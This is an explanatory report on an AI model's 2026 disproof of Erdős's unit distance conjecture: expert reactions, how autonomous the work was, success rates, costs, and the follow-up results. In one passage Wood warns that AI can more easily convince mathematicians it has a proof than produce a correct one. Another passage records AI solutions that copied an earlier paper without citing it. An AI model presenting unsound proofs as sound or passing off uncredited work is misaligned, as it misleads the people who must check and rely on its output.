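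To make the comparison more precise, he used an idea from his research group that he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It bases the difficulty of a proof roughly on the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, an expert without them could still try all 2^k possibilities, so the group measures difficulty as something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hints. An expert missing three bits of hints would have eight possibilities to try, and one missing twenty bits would have about a million.

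For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Choosing between proof and disproof is nominally one bit, but Gowers argued that a surprising hint should count for more. For example, this hint would be worth five bits to someone who gave Erdős a 1 in 32 chance of being wrong. The next hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid, which is routine. Sawin suggested a third hint, which is to use number fields of increasing degree but keep the primes bounded in size.

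Gowers judged the whole series of hints to be fairly short, even allowing for surprise. He guessed that the hints for Guth and Katz's proof would be quite a bit longer, though he called this wild speculation. If he is right, the problem suited a machine because a short series of hints can be found by search, and a model can search for longer and across more subjects than a person. Each extra bit of information doubles the work, so this advantage would run out quickly on proofs that need long series, unless models get better at guessing which hints to try.

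Gasarch agreed that a counterexample seems less impressive than a proof would have been. He would have liked to see whether OpenAI's model could find Guth and Katz's proof, but that proof has been public for years, so the model could have learned it in training.

Gowers did not find this very reassuring. He bet that progress was not about to stall, and that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not explain away as easier than expected. He also guessed that AI would soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions.

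### Patience and belief

Bloom explained why people had missed the construction by listing what a good mathematician would have needed in order to find it:

1. to spend significant time on the unit distance problem;
2. to try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős always believed it;
3. to think that other number fields were worth a long exploration;
4. to know enough class field theory to see that suitable fields exist.

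Each of the four conditions is unremarkable on its own, but very few people would have met them all. Bloom wrote that the AI did, and that it often gets its most surprising results by persisting with an approach that a person would have decided was not worth the time. OpenAI met the first condition by including the problem in a test set. The model's persistence and wide knowledge mattered for the other three.

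Tsimerman's own attempt shows how the third condition could fail. He considered families of number fields of bounded degree and thought of letting the degree grow, but saw that as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He faced too many choices at once, including the size of the primes and how many of them should split, to keep a guiding intuition. He suggested that AI can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed, though he said this was not yet reliably true. He also warned against calling a finished proof obvious.

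Keith Devlin, who once worked on a paper with Erdős, wrote about the disproof for the Mathematical Association of America in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*. He called it a real mathematical discovery that a leading journal would publish. He attributed the result to the model working from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and then applying known approaches until one worked. He wrote that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

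Wood believes that if someone had assembled the companion paper's experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Nobody can check this, and people tend to underestimate a problem's difficulty once they know the answer. More importantly, she argues that nobody had a reason to assemble that group before the model's proof. On her account, the model mainly helped by showing that a counterexample was worth looking for, which is valuable even if people could have found one themselves.

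How much the disproof implies for the rest of mathematics depends on how many well-known problems have short, clever solutions. Litt compared it to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which both solved well-known problems this way. Such cases have been rare. Litt told Scientific American that the AI "got lucky" in finding one, but guessed that mathematicians were about to discover that such problems are "not that rare". In his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, he thought that well-known problems more often need new theory and that AI had so far had minimal impact.

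Wood also gave two warnings against reading too much into a single success. The first was that the announcement left out all the times AI had wrongly claimed a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom later supplied some of this context in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave five AI models 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

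Her second warning was that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature, which makes its originality harder to judge. Abouzaid and colleagues found the same fault in the second round of First Proof, where several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it.

### Invited praise

OpenAI had an interest in what the mathematicians it invited would write, but according to Scientific American, it had no direct part in writing the commentary. Outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's chain of thought, not its original output. The editing could affect Shankar's observation that most of the model's effort went into finding a counterexample, but not anyone's judgement of the proof.

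Bloom is the hardest of the nine to dismiss as biased toward OpenAI. Seven months earlier he had publicly corrected an OpenAI executive, a contrast that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* also drew. In May he wrote in the company's own companion paper that his surprise was "dampened slightly" when he learned the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw how it worked. OpenAI quoted his "moderated yes" at length in its announcement but ended the quotation just before the paragraph about disappointment.

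Tsimerman is now less independent than he appeared in May. In July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, Quanta Magazine reported. Some readers may discount his praise for that reason, but Gowers and Alon gave similar verdicts.

The favourable comments from people OpenAI did not invite are not fully independent either. Gasarch wrote that he trusted the companion paper on whether the AI had produced the proof, and Devlin listed Scientific American's report among his sources. Better evidence predates the result. A standard reference book from 2005 called the unit distance problem possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry, and Bloom put it in his top ten about five weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

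## How much of the work was the AI's own, and how often does it succeed?

Litt and Gowers praised the disproof partly because they understood that the model had found it without help. Outsiders can check some of that claim against documents OpenAI has published, but they have to rely on the company's account for the rest. That account doesn't include how often the model fails.

### From a list of problems to a paper

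OpenAI included a statement on AI use in its paper. Combined with the announcement, it gives this order of events:

1. OpenAI ran the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", as part of a wider test of whether advanced models can contribute to research.
2. An AI system wrote the statement of the unit distance problem that went into the prompt.
3. The model returned a complete answer, about three pages long.
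4. A pipeline of AI graders assessed the answer and reported high confidence that it was correct.
5. Only then did researchers and mathematicians inside OpenAI examine it carefully.
6. They checked and rewrote it with the help of AI, then sent a draft to outside mathematicians, who confirmed the proof.
7. People edited the final paper, reorganising the proofs and adding references and explanations.

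Before the graders reported, people had built the model, assembled the collection and set up the pipeline, but according to this account, nobody had contributed a mathematical idea.

Alon and colleagues give a matching account in a footnote, writing that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then refined the exposition with Codex. "One shot" means that the proof came out in a single response rather than through a conversation. Earlier attempts may have failed, and OpenAI hasn't said how many there were.

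The prompt contains no hint about method. It includes the strong form of the conjecture, the criteria for a proof or a disproof, and an instruction to produce one or the other. It also rules out partial progress, so even an improvement on the 1984 upper bound would not have counted, although OpenAI noted in the paper that this would be a major advance.

The prompt did not include Gowers's first hint, to look for a counterexample, but it gave the two outcomes equal space, which is more than most specialists had done. Gowers said he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. The neutral wording may have helped the model a little because it did not favor the answer mathematicians had believed for eighty years. The model also proved more than the prompt required. To refute the strong form, it only had to beat Erdős's bound for every value of the constant C, but it proved a bound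 that is a fixed power of n.

### What outsiders can read

OpenAI published the prompt and the model's final answer word for word, as it stood before any grading or rewriting. The answer is the most important document for judging who did the work. It contains the choice of number fields, the argument that the tower is infinite, the count of unit-length steps and the projection to the plane. The later versions explain these steps better but didn't supply any that were missing.

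The reasoning that led to the answer is less open to inspection. OpenAI describes its *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* as a "rewritten summary". The AI newsletter Latent Space reports in *OpenAI GPT-next disproves 80 year old Erdős planar unit distance problem* (2026) that this summary is 125 pages long, so the original text may have been much longer.

Much of the summary describes dead ends. In an early one, the model took d unit steps in unrelated directions and considered every point reachable by adding up some of them. This gives 2^d points, each one unit away from d others. Ten steps give 1,024 points and 5,120 unit-distance pairs, or five pairs per point. For n points, the number of pairs per point grows only like log n, far slower than in Erdős's grid. The model then tried evenly spaced points on a circle, powers of the single number (3 + 4i)/5,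 and dense arrangements over finite number systems that do not carry over to the real plane. In each case it worked out why the idea fell short.

Any arrangement of points can be replaced by one with the same unit distances whose coordinates are algebraic numbers, but the number field containing those coordinates may have an enormous degree. The model first treated this as an obstacle, then changed direction, writing that the degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and that "number fields deserve a closer look". Arul Shankar, who read the chain of thought for the companion paper, noticed that the model later went from moving quickly through ideas to working methodically towards the proof, once it had reached the crucial idea.

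The summary is decent evidence that the idea came from the model, since it shows a plausible route to the idea with no outside suggestion. It is weaker evidence than the raw text would be, because a reader can't tell what the rewriting removed. OpenAI also withheld the details of the model's training, how many problems were in the collection, how many times the model was run on each, and how many wrong answers its graders accepted.

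### Generated or assisted?

The best-known challenge came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. According to *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, Marcus considers the proof AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism, relying mostly on an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport.

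The final answer that OpenAI printed is already a proof. Unless OpenAI misrepresented that document, Newport was mistaken about who wrote the proof. He wrote that the model had helped to identify a counterexample, and that professional mathematicians found it in a long transcript of the model's reasoning, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a proof. This is the point that matters most for calling the result "assisted". If mathematicians had done that work, the human share would be large, because recognising one sound argument among a hundred pages of failed ones takes expertise.

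Newport's other observations hold up better. He thought the main technical news was that a model had done this by reasoning alone, without the elaborate scaffolds that most AI systems for mathematics had used. That strengthens the case that the AI did the work on its own.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joined the discussion under William Gasarch's post on the separate question of credit. Gasarch had noted that the paper named no human authors, and suggested that Lijie Chen, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney should perhaps have been listed. Bubeck replied that the proof was an achievement of the whole company, and that it was inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel" when so much goes into creating such a model. He was, if anything, emphasising how much human work came before the prompt, not denying human involvement.

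OpenAI's paper describes the problem as solved "in a completely automated fashion". Gowers also says that nobody intervened, but he counts only intervention after the model "had been trained and then given the problem to solve". His claim is therefore compatible with Bubeck's point, which is about building the model.

An anonymous commenter on Gasarch's post raised the harder objection that companies try many prompts, watch the runs, and adjust the system after each failure, so the published prompt could be the last of a long series. Another reader answered that OpenAI's statement suggested it had not kept rewriting the prompt, but assumed that the company had tried other open problems too. The first commenter insisted that hidden tuning was "certain", but as evidence cited only how such experiments usually work and OpenAI's interest in a share listing.

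The objection contains two accusations. The more serious is that OpenAI's staff tuned the system on the unit distance problem until it worked, which would make OpenAI's explicit statement that it had not targeted the model at this problem false. The milder is that OpenAI ran the same model on many problems and announced the best result, which would contradict nothing it wrote. The second is much more likely, and it matters for estimating how often the model succeeds but doesn't change who found the proof.

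Gasarch thought the question was hard and that there might be a continuum between the two labels. He settled on "AI-generated" because he trusted Alon and colleagues. Their expertise makes them excellent judges of the proof, but they depended largely on OpenAI, as everyone else does, to know how it was produced.

People contributed a great deal after the model had finished. Thomas Bloom wrote that the original proof was completely valid but that human researchers had significantly improved it. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that one splitting prime was enough where the model had used many. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" for a different reason. The model had carefully balanced the number of splitting primes against the number of ramified ones, but earlier work on class field towers already allowed as many splitting primes as one likes. They also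 found that towers built in steps of degree 2 are easier to write down than the model's towers, which used steps of degree 3. The model's chain of thought explains that choice only with a passing remark about "nuisances".

These improvements made the result easier to check and build on, but they came after a valid proof existed, so they don't change who found it. The proof's validity is not in doubt, since there are now versions in Lean, including one in *Beyond the Library* (2026) that takes two older theorems as given. On the published evidence, it is fair to call the discovery "autonomous" if the word allows for people posing the problem and checking the answer, although the paper that most mathematicians will read is better described as "assisted".

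### The success-rate chart

After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute (the computing power spent while a model works) and published a chart of the success rates. According to Understanding AI's reading of the chart, the model solves the problem only about half the time even with the most compute. *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026), a post on a small news blog, gives the highest success rate as 48%.

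A rate near one half is high for a problem open for eighty years. If each run succeeds 48% of the time and the runs are independent, two runs give a 73% chance of at least one proof and five runs give 96%. The original success was therefore not a fluke. The chart also makes it less likely that the result depended on careful steering, though OpenAI doesn't give the prompt or the number of runs behind each point in the accompanying text.

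It's less clear how lucky the first success was, because OpenAI didn't say where on the chart that run would fall. With the largest budget, OpenAI would have needed about two attempts on average. If the run had a smaller budget and, say, a 5% chance of success, OpenAI would have needed 14 attempts for a better than even chance of at least one proof.

The chart doesn't show how the model does on other open problems. OpenAI picked this problem for the experiment because the model had already solved it. If the model could solve this problem half the time and had no chance on any other in the collection, the chart would still rise to about 50%. A chart for the whole collection would have been far more informative about research, and OpenAI had presumably done most of the runs needed to make one.

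The success rate and its dependence on computing power both matter for planning. If more test-time compute turns rare successes into common ones, a company that can afford it may solve problems that look out of reach at ordinary budgets. But results on one problem are little help in predicting how much compute a harder problem would need before its success rate began to rise, or whether it would rise at all.

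### One success out of how many?

Melanie Matchett Wood's warning about unseen failures applies here. Daniel Litt wrote in the companion paper that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some portion of them. The larger that portion, the faster this method produces discoveries.

OpenAI called the test set only "a collection" and didn't say whether the model had solved anything in it besides the unit distance problem, so the model's success rate could be one in 10 or one in 1,000. A laboratory that ran the model on 500 similar problems a month could expect about 50 solutions a month at the first rate, but only one every two months at the second.

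Even if the number of attempts were known, the success rate could still be very uncertain. For one success in 10 independent attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Problems also differ greatly in difficulty, so the success rate on one list of problems may not apply to another. And famous problems draw more attention than obscure ones, so the public is more likely to hear about the list on which the model happened to do well.

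Failed answers also take up mathematicians' time if they look correct. If the AI graders wrongly accepted 2% of failed answers, they would probably pass no false proofs among 10 problems. Among 1,000 problems they would pass about 20, and mathematicians would have to examine all of them for each real proof. OpenAI has not published an error rate for its graders. Wood thought that in many cases it would be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians were not sufficiently prepared for this.

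Adamczewski and Bloom at least gave the number of problems attempted in the test they published later in 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the 68 open problems, or about two. Their list was probably harder than OpenAI's, because by then people had already tried many models on Erdős's problems. The result still shows how different AI's record looks when someone fixes the list in advance and counts the failures.

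### What a run cost

OpenAI did not give the cost of the proof in its announcement. The newsletter Latent Space put "for under $1000" in its headline but described this figure as speculation, along with a running time of under 32 hours and the idea that the model was GPT 5.6.

An estimate like this depends on how much text the model generated, how fast, and the cost per unit of text. Outsiders had to guess all three because the model was unreleased. If it was much more expensive to run than public models, the true cost could be well above $1,000. Newport guessed that it was "massively expensive to prompt". Noam Brown of OpenAI, however, said the company had not pushed the model to its limit, according to Latent Space.

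Even if the estimate is right, it covers only one successful run. It leaves out failed runs on the same problem, runs on the other problems in the collection, the AI graders, and the time people spent checking the proof. It also leaves out the cost of training the model, though OpenAI would have paid most of that anyway.

These omissions can change the figure greatly. At $1,000 per problem, each solution costs $10,000 if one problem in 10 is solved, and $1 million if one in 1,000 is. If GPT-6 Astra used its full budget of $300 on each of 68 problems from Adamczewski and Bloom's list, the total was $20,400, or about $10,000 for each of the two it solved. That is ten times the headline figure, and it doesn't include checking. It might still be cheap for a new theorem, since it would pay a mathematician's salary for only a month or two.

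### Could another system have found it?

Other systems soon came close to producing the proof, so the result may not depend heavily on how OpenAI trained its unreleased model. However, they all had the advantage of starting after the answer was public. Understanding AI reported that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, to disprove the conjecture after giving it a small hint. The hint matters because knowing where to look was a large part of the difficulty.

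A more elaborate attempt appeared in September. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, describe a scaffold from Google Research that organises many calls to a language model into something like a research project. It works in stages:

- Many copies of the model propose strategies, and other copies try to refute them.
- Further copies merge small random groups of proposals, keeping the objections attached, until one strategy is left.
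- If that strategy is concrete enough, the scaffold divides the proof into sections and works on them separately. If not, it goes back to exploring.
- Reviewers, also copies of the model, check the assembled proof and send errors back for repair or call for a new strategy.

The scaffold also keeps a record of partial results and failed approaches for later rounds to use. On 300 proof tasks drawn from theoretical computer science papers, an automated grader accepted 30.3% of the proofs that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced on its own and 54.0% of those it produced inside Colosseum.

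Lin and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in this scaffold on the unit distance problem with internet access switched off. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft based on infinite towers of number fields. They call this an independent rediscovery of the "central architecture" of OpenAI's solution. The run may have used a lot of computing. Some of Colosseum's exploration stages begin with slightly more than 100 proposals, and 15 stages of that size would mean over 1,500 before any merging.

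The draft should not count as a second proof yet. Lin and colleagues write that it was "pursuing" a bound of the form n^(1+ε) with an explicit ε, which is weaker than saying it proved one. They point to papers with complete proofs for the five research results they list separately, but for this draft they point to a file on GitHub and mention no expert review or Lean check.

The draft's method may also differ from OpenAI's in an important detail. Lin and colleagues say it uses "relative unit groups". In number theory, a unit is an algebraic integer whose inverse is also an algebraic integer; the term is unrelated to unit distance. OpenAI's model considered such units early on but rejected them because the fields it was using contain only finitely many with absolute value 1. It got its unit-length steps from the factors of primes instead. The Colosseum draft must therefore use either a broader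 notion of unit or a different type of field, and someone needs to check that the substitute works.

With the internet switched off, the system couldn't look up the solution, but Gemini could already have seen the proof in training. Lin and colleagues don't give a training cutoff. Exposure is unlikely, though, because Latent Space's newsletter on the disproof also covers Google's launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a later generation, so Google had probably finished training 3.1 Pro before OpenAI's proof became public.

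But the experimenters knew the answer, and they chose a problem they knew an AI could solve. Their account doesn't quote the question they gave the system. If they asked for a counterexample, they supplied Gowers's first hint. They report one run and don't say whether there were others, so Colosseum's success rate on this problem is as uncertain as OpenAI's is on its full collection.

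## Did the result speed up other mathematicians' work?

The work that followed the disproof is the most direct place to look for acceleration, because anything built on the result has a date. People improved the bound within days and applied the method to other problems over the next six months. It is much harder to tell how much of this work would have happened anyway.

### Five days of better exponents

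The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues gave an exponent only 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. The gain is so small because they used a single splitting prime, 101, and needed powers of its factors up to about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ to get enough choices. Such high powers make the set of points enormous compared with the number of unit distances per point. Sawin relaxed the splitting condition so that he could use small primes such as 2, 3 and 5. He needed powers no higher than 50 and got an exponent of 1.014114.

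His paper also turned the search for a better exponent into a problem that people could attack with a computer. One has to choose:

- a set T of odd primes that ramify in the tower of fields
- a set S of primes whose factors supply the choices
- a power for each prime in S
- a radius at which to cut off the lattice

These choices determine two numbers, N and D, and the exponent is 1 + N/D. On a logarithmic scale, N measures how fast the number of unit distances per point grows with the degree of the field, and D measures how fast the number of points grows. Sawin's choices give N ≈ 3.88 and D ≈ 275, so raising the degree by one multiplies the unit distances per point by about 49, but the number of points by about 10¹¹⁹.

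The tower must also be infinite. In Sawin's setting, it is infinite if |T| + |S| + 1 ≤ (|T| − 1)²/4 and no prime in S splits in the quadratic field at the bottom of the tower. His 13 primes in T allow at most 22 in S. A larger T allows many more, but it also raises the discriminant, which lowers N. Sawin wrote that he had not optimised these choices very carefully, so there was obvious room for improvement.

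Others began building on the result almost immediately. On 21 May mlewko, a user of Bloom's Erdős problems forum, posted a better choice of primes, found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, that more than doubled Sawin's gain. The discussion then moved to MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, where contributors began changing the argument as well as the numbers. In June the computer scientist Michael Emmerich published an automated search for the best parameters, *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates* (Emmerich, 2026). The table combines his results with those listed in *Erdős unit distance exponent*.

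| Date in 2026 | Exponent | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ | Alon and colleagues | First explicit value |
| By 21 May | 1.0141 | Sawin | Small primes, low powers, better class number bounds |
| 21 May | 1.0318 | mlewko, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 74 primes in T and 1,082 in S |
| 22 May | 1.0333 | spiderduckpig | A finer test for whether the tower is infinite |
| 22–25 May | 1.0345, then 1.0358 | Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Better estimates in the number theory and the geometry |
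| June | 1.0152 and 1.031 | Emmerich | Automated search with Sawin's T, then with 67 primes in T |

Naslund's 1.03583 is the best exponent credited to a named person. The mathematician Terence Tao still gave it as the record on 4 July in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. Emmerich mentions MathOverflow updates from June that exceed 1.036, but doesn't say who made them. The public table marks every entry after Sawin's as unverified.

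On 25 May another contributor, Tseng, claimed an exponent of about 1.0316 for every sufficiently large n. The exponent is below the record, but the claim is broader than OpenAI's theorem, which covers only infinitely many n.

Progress was fast but soon slowed. The exponent rose by more than 0.02 between 21 and 25 May, then by very little in June. Naslund's value is only about 15% of the way from 1 to 1.243, the upper limit Sawin found for the method.

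The upper bound is still n^(4/3), and Tao explains why it is so hard to improve. Suppose we join two points whenever the vertical gap between them is the square of the horizontal gap, so that a parabola replaces the unit circle. In a grid n^(1/3) points wide and n^(2/3) tall, a typical point then has about n^(1/3) neighbours, which gives about n^(4/3) pairs. A better upper bound for unit distances must therefore use some property of circles that parabolas lack, and the new constructions don't provide one.

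### What the Lean versions add

There are at least two versions of OpenAI's proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* describes one of 14,831 lines, which a system called Theo wrote using Anthropic's Claude models. Another, by a system called Aleph Prover, has about 33,000 lines. Both assume the same two theorems without proof: a result of Golod and Shafarevich used to show that the tower is infinite, and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations in its group. Theo's developers checked by hand that their statements of both theorems matched the published ones.

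Lean adds only a little to the human checking of this theorem, because the proof is short and several experts in the relevant number theory had already confirmed it. Victor Wang, who co-wrote the companion paper, thought people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. Lean would matter more for such an argument. When Theo's developers ran it on a paper from a leading computer science conference, it found a false lemma in the published proof.

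The low cost of both versions also suggests that this kind of checking could become routine. Theo's run on the unit distance proof would have cost about $2,500 at list prices, but its developers paid much less because they used a flat-rate subscription.

Theo's version proves that some positive δ exists but doesn't give its size, so it isn't evidence for 1.014 or any later exponent, even though the later exponents need checking far more than OpenAI's theorem does.

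### The method on other problems

Bloom predicted in May that many algebraic number theorists would take "a close look at other open problems in discrete geometry" in the coming months. Only papers that use the disproof's method, rather than merely cite it, should count as evidence for this prediction. The method repeats a small gain across the many coordinates of a high-degree number field. The gain and the size of the set both grow exponentially with the degree, so the gain becomes a fixed power of the set's size. Pohoata (2026) named this "vertical amplification" in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*.

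*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent follow-up, appeared before the end of May. The conjecture, usually credited to Erdős and Szemerédi, is that any finite set A of numbers has either nearly |A|² different sums of two members or nearly |A|² different products. For example, the numbers from 1 to n have few sums but many products, while the first n powers of 2 have few products but many sums. The counterexample multiplies a box of algebraic integers, which has few sums, by a set of units (invertible algebraic integers), which has few products. The degree of the field has to grow, so the conjecture could still hold for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

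Pohoata announced the next result on 1 June. György Elekes had conjectured that a polynomial in two variables takes nearly n² different values on any n × n grid of inputs, unless it is essentially addition or multiplication. Pohoata's counterexample is x + y + (x − y)². After rescaling, its values all leave square remainders when divided by certain primes. For the prime 101, only 51 of the 101 possible remainders are squares. In a field of degree 20 where 101 splits completely, this restriction applies 20 times, which leaves about one in 860,000 possible combinations of remainders.

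In November, Cairo, Fenves and colleagues (2026) applied the method to harmonic analysis. *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* disproves the local Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, which proposed a limit on how strongly certain waves can concentrate on a region, based on how much of the region lies along any one line. The proof starts from a small gain in an earlier counterexample to a global version, multiplies it over many dimensions, and uses a high-degree number field to bring the result back to the real line. The disproof rules out one proposed route to some of the central results in harmonic analysis.

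Two papers that go less far beyond the disproof also count as follow-up work. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (2026) uses the same kind of fields to study how much information two parties must exchange to solve a geometric problem. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) shows that grids from high-degree fields are a "robust" counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

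Lemley and Chew (2026) found a limit to the method. In *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, they proved that the sum-product construction can't work inside any single number field, whatever the sizes of its parts. A fixed field isn't enough for unit distances either.

Other papers are easy to mistake for work that the disproof sped up. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) is at best a borderline case. It uses number fields of high degree, but it needs no towers or splitting primes and describes its use of the fields as very different from the disproof's.

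*Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (Rodis, 2026) cites OpenAI and Sawin but uses neither's method. Rodis's computer search found a set of 2,411,001 points with about 33 million unit distances. He says this gives an exponent above 1.17 and surpasses the theoretical lower bound. A single finite set can't show that, because the bound describes growth as the number of points goes to infinity. Erdős's 1946 grid also does better at this size. A 1,552 × 1,552 grid, shrunk by a factor of √32045, has slightly fewer points but about 66 million unit distances.

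That leaves at least five new results that use the method, and one about its limits, in a little over six months. Bloom was right that the number theory would be useful elsewhere, but he expected the activity to be in discrete geometry, and the largest results are in neighbouring fields. Other mathematicians may have tried the method in discrete geometry without success, since failed attempts seldom become papers. Sawin looked at two other distance problems there and found serious obstacles.

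### Attention drawn from other work

Mathematicians spent time on the disproof that they could have spent on other work. Daniel Litt wrote that he spent much of a weekend "nerd-sniped" into thinking about optimisations and variants. He thought other people's ideas had since overtaken these.

Some of the effort was also duplicated. On the day that mlewko posted an exponent of 1.03184, the blog post *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) used the same AI model to claim 1.03172. Emmerich learned of the MathOverflow discussion only after posting three versions of his paper, and by then the best exponent there was higher than his.

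The wasted effort may have been small. One of Emmerich's main searches took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer, and he isn't a specialist in number theory, so he probably wasn't neglecting a problem in that field. The diversion led Sawin and Bloom to the sum-product disproof. The net effect depends on what all these people would otherwise have done, and there is no record of that.

### What a causal claim would need

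The link to the sum-product result is unusually clear because Bloom and colleagues describe it themselves. They write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to revisit the possibility of a disproof using number fields of large degree. "Revisit" suggests that they had considered the idea before. They also say that people produced the proof, apart from a short lemma that GPT-5.5 Pro suggested.

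An experiment from July helps to show what the disproof contributed. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) asked the model to prove the conjecture false, with web search switched off. He used a version from 23 April, before either disproof was public. The model succeeded in 7 of 8 trials, and two of its proofs used a construction without units that differs from all the public ones.

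So a public model could already do the mathematics in April, at least if someone told it which answer to aim for. Huang told it the answer and said that mathematicians had accepted the result. He suggests that asking for a proof and a disproof in separate runs could avoid this hint, at about twice the cost, but he didn't report trying it. His result fits Melanie Matchett Wood's view that OpenAI's model helped mainly by showing that a counterexample was worth looking for.

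The size of the speed-up depends on how long mathematicians would otherwise have gone on believing Erdős's conjecture. If someone would have found the unit distance counterexample within a year anyway, the follow-up papers arrived about a year early. If it would have taken another twenty years, the gain is much larger. A human proof of the same theorem would probably have led to much the same papers, so AI mostly made them appear sooner.

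The most important missing evidence is a comparison with similarly famous human breakthroughs. Weak first bounds from human results can also improve quickly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and within months an open online project had cut that figure to 4,680. A fair comparison would require choosing a set of such results in advance and counting the papers that used each one's method over the same number of months. It would also need the rate of new results in the same fields before May 2026.

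Even then, older breakthroughs would make an imperfect control group, because the mathematicians who followed them up had no AI to help. Mlewko and Naslund used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and some of their speed comes from that tool rather than the unit distance disproof. Human results from 2026 would be a better comparison, and the sum-product disproof is an obvious candidate. The communication complexity paper takes its number fields from the sum-product disproof, and Lemley and Chew study that disproof's construction, so some of the work that followed OpenAI's result also followed a human result.

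## Was it the start of a run of discoveries?

The unit distance disproof came early in a run of discoveries. Between July and November 2026, AI systems settled other well-known problems, most of them in different fields and several much harder. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Claims about AI's mathematical ability therefore no longer have to rest on a single proof. It is still hard to tell how fast the discoveries are coming, because companies mostly announce their successes.

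### Six months of results

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Age | System | What people did | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (false) | 80 years | Unreleased OpenAI model | Posed the problem, rewrote the proof | Outside experts, later Lean |
| 10 July | Cycle double cover conjecture (true) | About 50 years | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public model | Wrote the prompt | Written proof |
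| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions (false) | 87 years | Claude Fable 5 | Suggested the problem, ran the model | Direct calculation, Lean |
| 1 August | Ten problems in mathematics and computer science | At least 10 years | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra | Prepared manuscripts and Lean proofs | Lean for all ten |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem (smooth flow can break down) | About 90 years | Unreleased OpenAI model, 10,000 agents | Chose the problem after hearing rumours | Lean |
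| 6 October | 372 problems | Varied | Unreleased OpenAI model | Supplied about 4,000 problems | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture (true) | 35 years | OpenAI model | Consulted experts on the release | Lean |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) | About 25 years | OpenAI model, and separately an internal Claude model | Recruited experts to study the proof | Lean |
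| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (true) | About 17 years | Physical Superintelligence's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model | Built the research system | Lean, outside experts |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (true) | 167 years | Claude | Guided the approach | Lean, independent checks |
| 23 November | Fast minimum spanning trees without randomness | Decades | 6.2 Astra | Verified and simplified the algorithm | The paper's three human authors |

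The cycle double cover conjecture is that if a network stays in one piece whenever a single edge is removed, it contains a collection of loops that together run along each edge exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the model was prompted to spend at least eight hours on the problem and returned a proof after one. He also lists two more conjectures that people announced as false before the end of July. One was about routing goods through a network, and James Clerk Maxwell made the other 153 years earlier.

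OpenAI's ten results of 1 August covered a wide range. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* lists tighter limits on packing spheres in high dimensions, results on three Erdős problems, and the first proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which are systems of symmetries that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. OpenAI wrote that the model generated the mathematical arguments and that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts ran to 249 pages and that the Lean files left no step unproven.

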